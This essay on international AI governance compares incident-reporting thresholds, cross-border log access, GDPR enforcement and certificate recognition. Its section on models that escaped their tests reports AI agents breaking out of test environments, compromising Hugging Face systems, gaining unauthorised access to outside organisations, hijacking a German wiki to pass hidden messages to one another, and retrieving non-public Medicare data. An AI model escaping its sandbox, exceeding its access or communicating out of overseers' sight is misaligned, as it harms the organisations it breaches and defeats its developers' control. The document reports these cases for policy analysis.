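California's law covers critical safety incidents, which involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York uses essentially the same definition. The case of the unwanted prams falls far short of this definition, and the Singapore firm also has no duty under either law.

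Other laws may still apply. The GDPR, for example, requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But no AI rule would make either company report the purchases as an AI incident. The German authorities might see some of the 500 complaints about duplicate orders, the French some of the 300, and the two states a few hundred more. Each set could look like ordinary trouble with online shopping, and only the firm would know that all 1,200 had the same cause.

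Reporting duties for a much larger fault would differ from place to place. Suppose the agent emptied the savings accounts of 200,000 people, who permanently lost €1,000 each. The €200 million loss would probably count as serious harm to property in the EU, so the developer would have to tell the AI Office if its model caused the loss. In California and New York, it would still have no duty to report, even if most of the victims lived there, because nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion. None of these rules would require anyone to inform Singapore, where the firm could fix the agent.

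### Models that escaped their tests

The reporting thresholds have already caused problems in real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google disclosed an incident involving Gemini in September. Most of the known incidents exposed no personal data.

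It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident was serious enough to trigger the EU's reporting duty. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, since it caused no death, infrastructure failure or serious damage. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

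OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, from May, in which its agents had used RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers, who had made that incident public, alleged that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

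Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote that it had not, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. Both articles may have been correct when published, because a Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived.

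Another dispute is whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

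The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Most of its duties begin when a company places a product on the EU market, and Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

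The Commission went further in its answer to Soares, saying that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is sensible policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale, but it is a less secure reading of the law. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission's case a little, but these companies had meant to test their models in isolation. Gori sees no clear consensus among lawyers, and a court may have to decide.

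For now the Commission has some power over OpenAI and Anthropic under either reading, because both sell other models in the EU. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It would find it harder to act against a laboratory that sold nothing in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned that a provider could say it had shut down the model and was now using another.

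California's rules apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, whether or not the model is on sale. But they define an incident so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. A model that escapes from a test and injures nobody could therefore be outside the EU's rules because it was unreleased, and outside California's because the damage was too small.

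### How Australia found out

The Australian case shows how long a government may have to wait when no rule tells a developer to warn it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- 19 June: The agent gets into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
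- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing old test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
- About 19 September: The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the incident.

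OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the access and for its response. It also conceded that it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation.

Of the 92 days in this timeline, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, another 29 before it sent the email, and nine more before the news reached the top of the Australian government. A legal deadline could have shortened only the middle period. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline, or by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline. Only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the first and longest period, and Australia was responsible for the last nine days.

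Neither state's rule would have helped in practice, because the incident did not clearly meet the threshold and the report would have gone to an American state. These rules and the AI Act also do not require a developer to warn a foreign government when the developer's agent has entered that government's website. Governments could agree on such a duty without agreeing on anything else about agents, but each would need to name an office that checks its email overnight.

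### Logs in other countries

To find out why the agent bought 1,200 unwanted items, an investigator would need records of what the model wrote, which tools the agent used and what the banks paid. Those records may be in the United States, Singapore and the shoppers' own countries. Each country's law can restrict which records leave the country, as the GDPR does with a German shopper's records.

China's stricter Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. If the Singapore firm switched to a Chinese model running on servers in China, a German prosecutor might need that approval to see what the model had produced.

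These laws obstruct foreign regulators, but they also protect people from foreign police, so abolishing them would be a poor solution. Investigators of a technical fault rarely need the shoppers' names. The Singapore firm could replace each name with a code and keep the times, amounts and tool versions. Because the firm could still link the codes back to people, it would usually need a legal basis for sending the records abroad, but the transfer would be easier to justify.

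Deletion is a more basic problem. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in Australia by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It might never have discovered the incident if a privacy rule or company policy had required it to delete those records after 30 days. Countries that want to investigate incidents together therefore need compatible rules on how long companies keep logs, as well as on who may see them.

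For agents, the problem of laws that keep logs from foreign investigators is still largely theoretical. Such a law was not the deciding factor in any of the 2026 incidents described here. The practical difficulty in Australia was that nobody there knew which records to ask for.

### The unpaid fines

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet without asking and sells searches of them, mainly to law enforcement. The authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it a total of roughly €100 million, by noyb's count. Italy and Greece each imposed €20 million, according to CPO Magazine, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

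The newsrooms Solomon and IrpiMedia checked whether Clearview had paid its fines. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (April 2025) reported that the company had paid nothing and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. Six months later, noyb said the company was still ignoring the authorities. Clearview had contested a fine only in the United Kingdom, where a final decision was then pending.

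The Greek authority could not deliver its decision. It sent the papers through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, the city where Clearview lists its legal address, but nobody from the company came to collect them. The authority also told Solomon that it could not collect the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Clearview never appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of many foreign companies.

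The underlying obstacle is that countries do not usually enforce one another's administrative fines. According to a 2021 study for the EDPB, cited by Solomon, GDPR fines might be unenforceable in countries such as the United States without a treaty. Greece has no such treaty with the United States. Making American privacy law identical to the GDPR would not by itself change this. Clearview also denies that the GDPR applies to it, arguing that it has no office or customers in the EU.

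Regulators have looked for someone against whom they can enforce the rules. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and began to examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison, as Foo and Marchandon reported for Reuters. Even unpaid, the fines may have done some good, since they make it harder for Clearview to open a business in Europe. But a Greek official told Solomon that the authority did not expect to collect the money.

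This risk mostly concerns smaller providers. Experts told Solomon that European enforcement had worked in several high-profile cases against companies with a presence in the EU, such as Google, Amazon and Meta. Google also develops leading AI models, and it could hardly abandon its European customers. The Singapore firm, however, might be able to ignore a German fine as Clearview ignored the Greek one. If the EU ever agreed to recognise Singaporean certificates, it could ask Singapore to help collect such fines in return.

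### One lead authority

Four European authorities fined Clearview separately because it had no EU establishment. The GDPR assigns a lead authority to companies that do have an establishment there. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish regulator, even about a complaint from Spain. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object, and the EDPB settles any remaining disagreements.

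This arrangement saves companies from dealing with many regulators, but it can be very slow. Schrems complained about Facebook in 2013, and the Irish authority did not fine its parent company, Meta, until May 2023. That case is extreme, because it went to the Court of Justice twice, which took up much of the decade. But the law firm Matheson notes that critics have complained about delays under the system more generally. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the problem to national authorities following different procedures for complaints under the same GDPR.

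The EU has responded with Regulation 2025/2518, published on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*). It came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027. An authority that receives a complaint will have six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. Further deadlines apply until the final decision. The reform harmonises procedure, but it cannot give a small authority more investigators. Nobody will know for some years whether it has made cases faster.

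A similar arrangement for agents would give the home country the leading role, so Singapore would investigate the duplicate purchases while Germany waited for a draft decision. This would be efficient if Singapore acted quickly, but delays would leave German shoppers poorly protected. Under the GDPR, the EDPB can overrule the lead authority, but no comparable body has authority over both Germany and Singapore.

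### Do companies move to weaker rules?

Many writers on AI regulation expect regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one place might move to another, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. But it names no developer that has moved and gives no figures, so this is a prediction rather than evidence of what AI companies have done.

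Privacy cases offer some hints. The facial search service PimEyes is believed to be registered in Belize, and Solomon found similar services based offshore. These cases fit the theory, but they show only where the companies are based, not why. A convincing study would have to separate the effect of privacy law from the effects of tax, secrecy and the cost of setting up a business.

Moving an office abroad also has limited benefits for a company. A German company that moved its agent business to Dubai would have the same duties towards German customers under the AI Act. It might benefit only if European authorities could no longer collect its fines. Clearview already had that advantage because it was American from the start.

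A company can also choose where to launch, which is easier than moving. Technology firms have held products back from Europe, and people in the EU can apparently use Clearview's search only through a virtual private network, which hides their location. Holding a product back spares a company some European rules, but it doesn't protect Europeans whose faces are in Clearview's database. And if Scannell is right about testing, a developer could keep a risky model outside the AI Act by not releasing it.

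### The case for different rules

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues for accepting the variety of national rules. It says that "fragmentation is not a failure" and predicts that the important decisions will come from the places where organisations use AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments. This is a better reason not to wait for a world regulator than it is to keep incompatible reporting rules, because a hospital can adapt an agent to its own needs and still report a serious fault in a common format.

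A stronger reason to want several regulators is that one can catch what another misses. In the Meta case, the Irish authority's draft decision contained no fine. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB instructed Ireland to impose one, which came to €1.2 billion. The AI Office likewise asked for more after OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents. If every government had agreed to accept whatever a developer told its home regulator, the AI Office might not have asked.

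Countries also learn from one another. In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own rules, with shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois. But all three states use nearly the same definition of an incident, so they may miss the same breakouts. If one of them had tried a lower threshold, the others could now be learning whether it produced useful warnings or many trivial reports.

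Recognizing other countries' certificates can weaken oversight, because a company that needs only one certificate may look for the most lenient certifier. Suppose three countries each test every agent, and each country's laboratory misses a certain dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the countries instead accept one another's results and the company uses a single laboratory, that laboratory misses the fault in 20% of cases. If one laboratory is careless and misses the fault 40% of the time, companies that want lenient testing will go there, and the fault will go undetected in their agents 40% of the time in all three countries.

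Real laboratories would do worse than 0.8%, because laboratories that use the same tests tend to miss the same faults. Testing everything three times is also expensive, especially for small firms. But the danger is real where clients pay their certifiers, as TRUSTe's clients did. Occasional retests by the host country would catch only some faulty agents, but they could show which laboratory kept passing them. Germany would then need to tell the other countries that accept that laboratory's certificates, or the agents the laboratory passed would keep their approval everywhere else.
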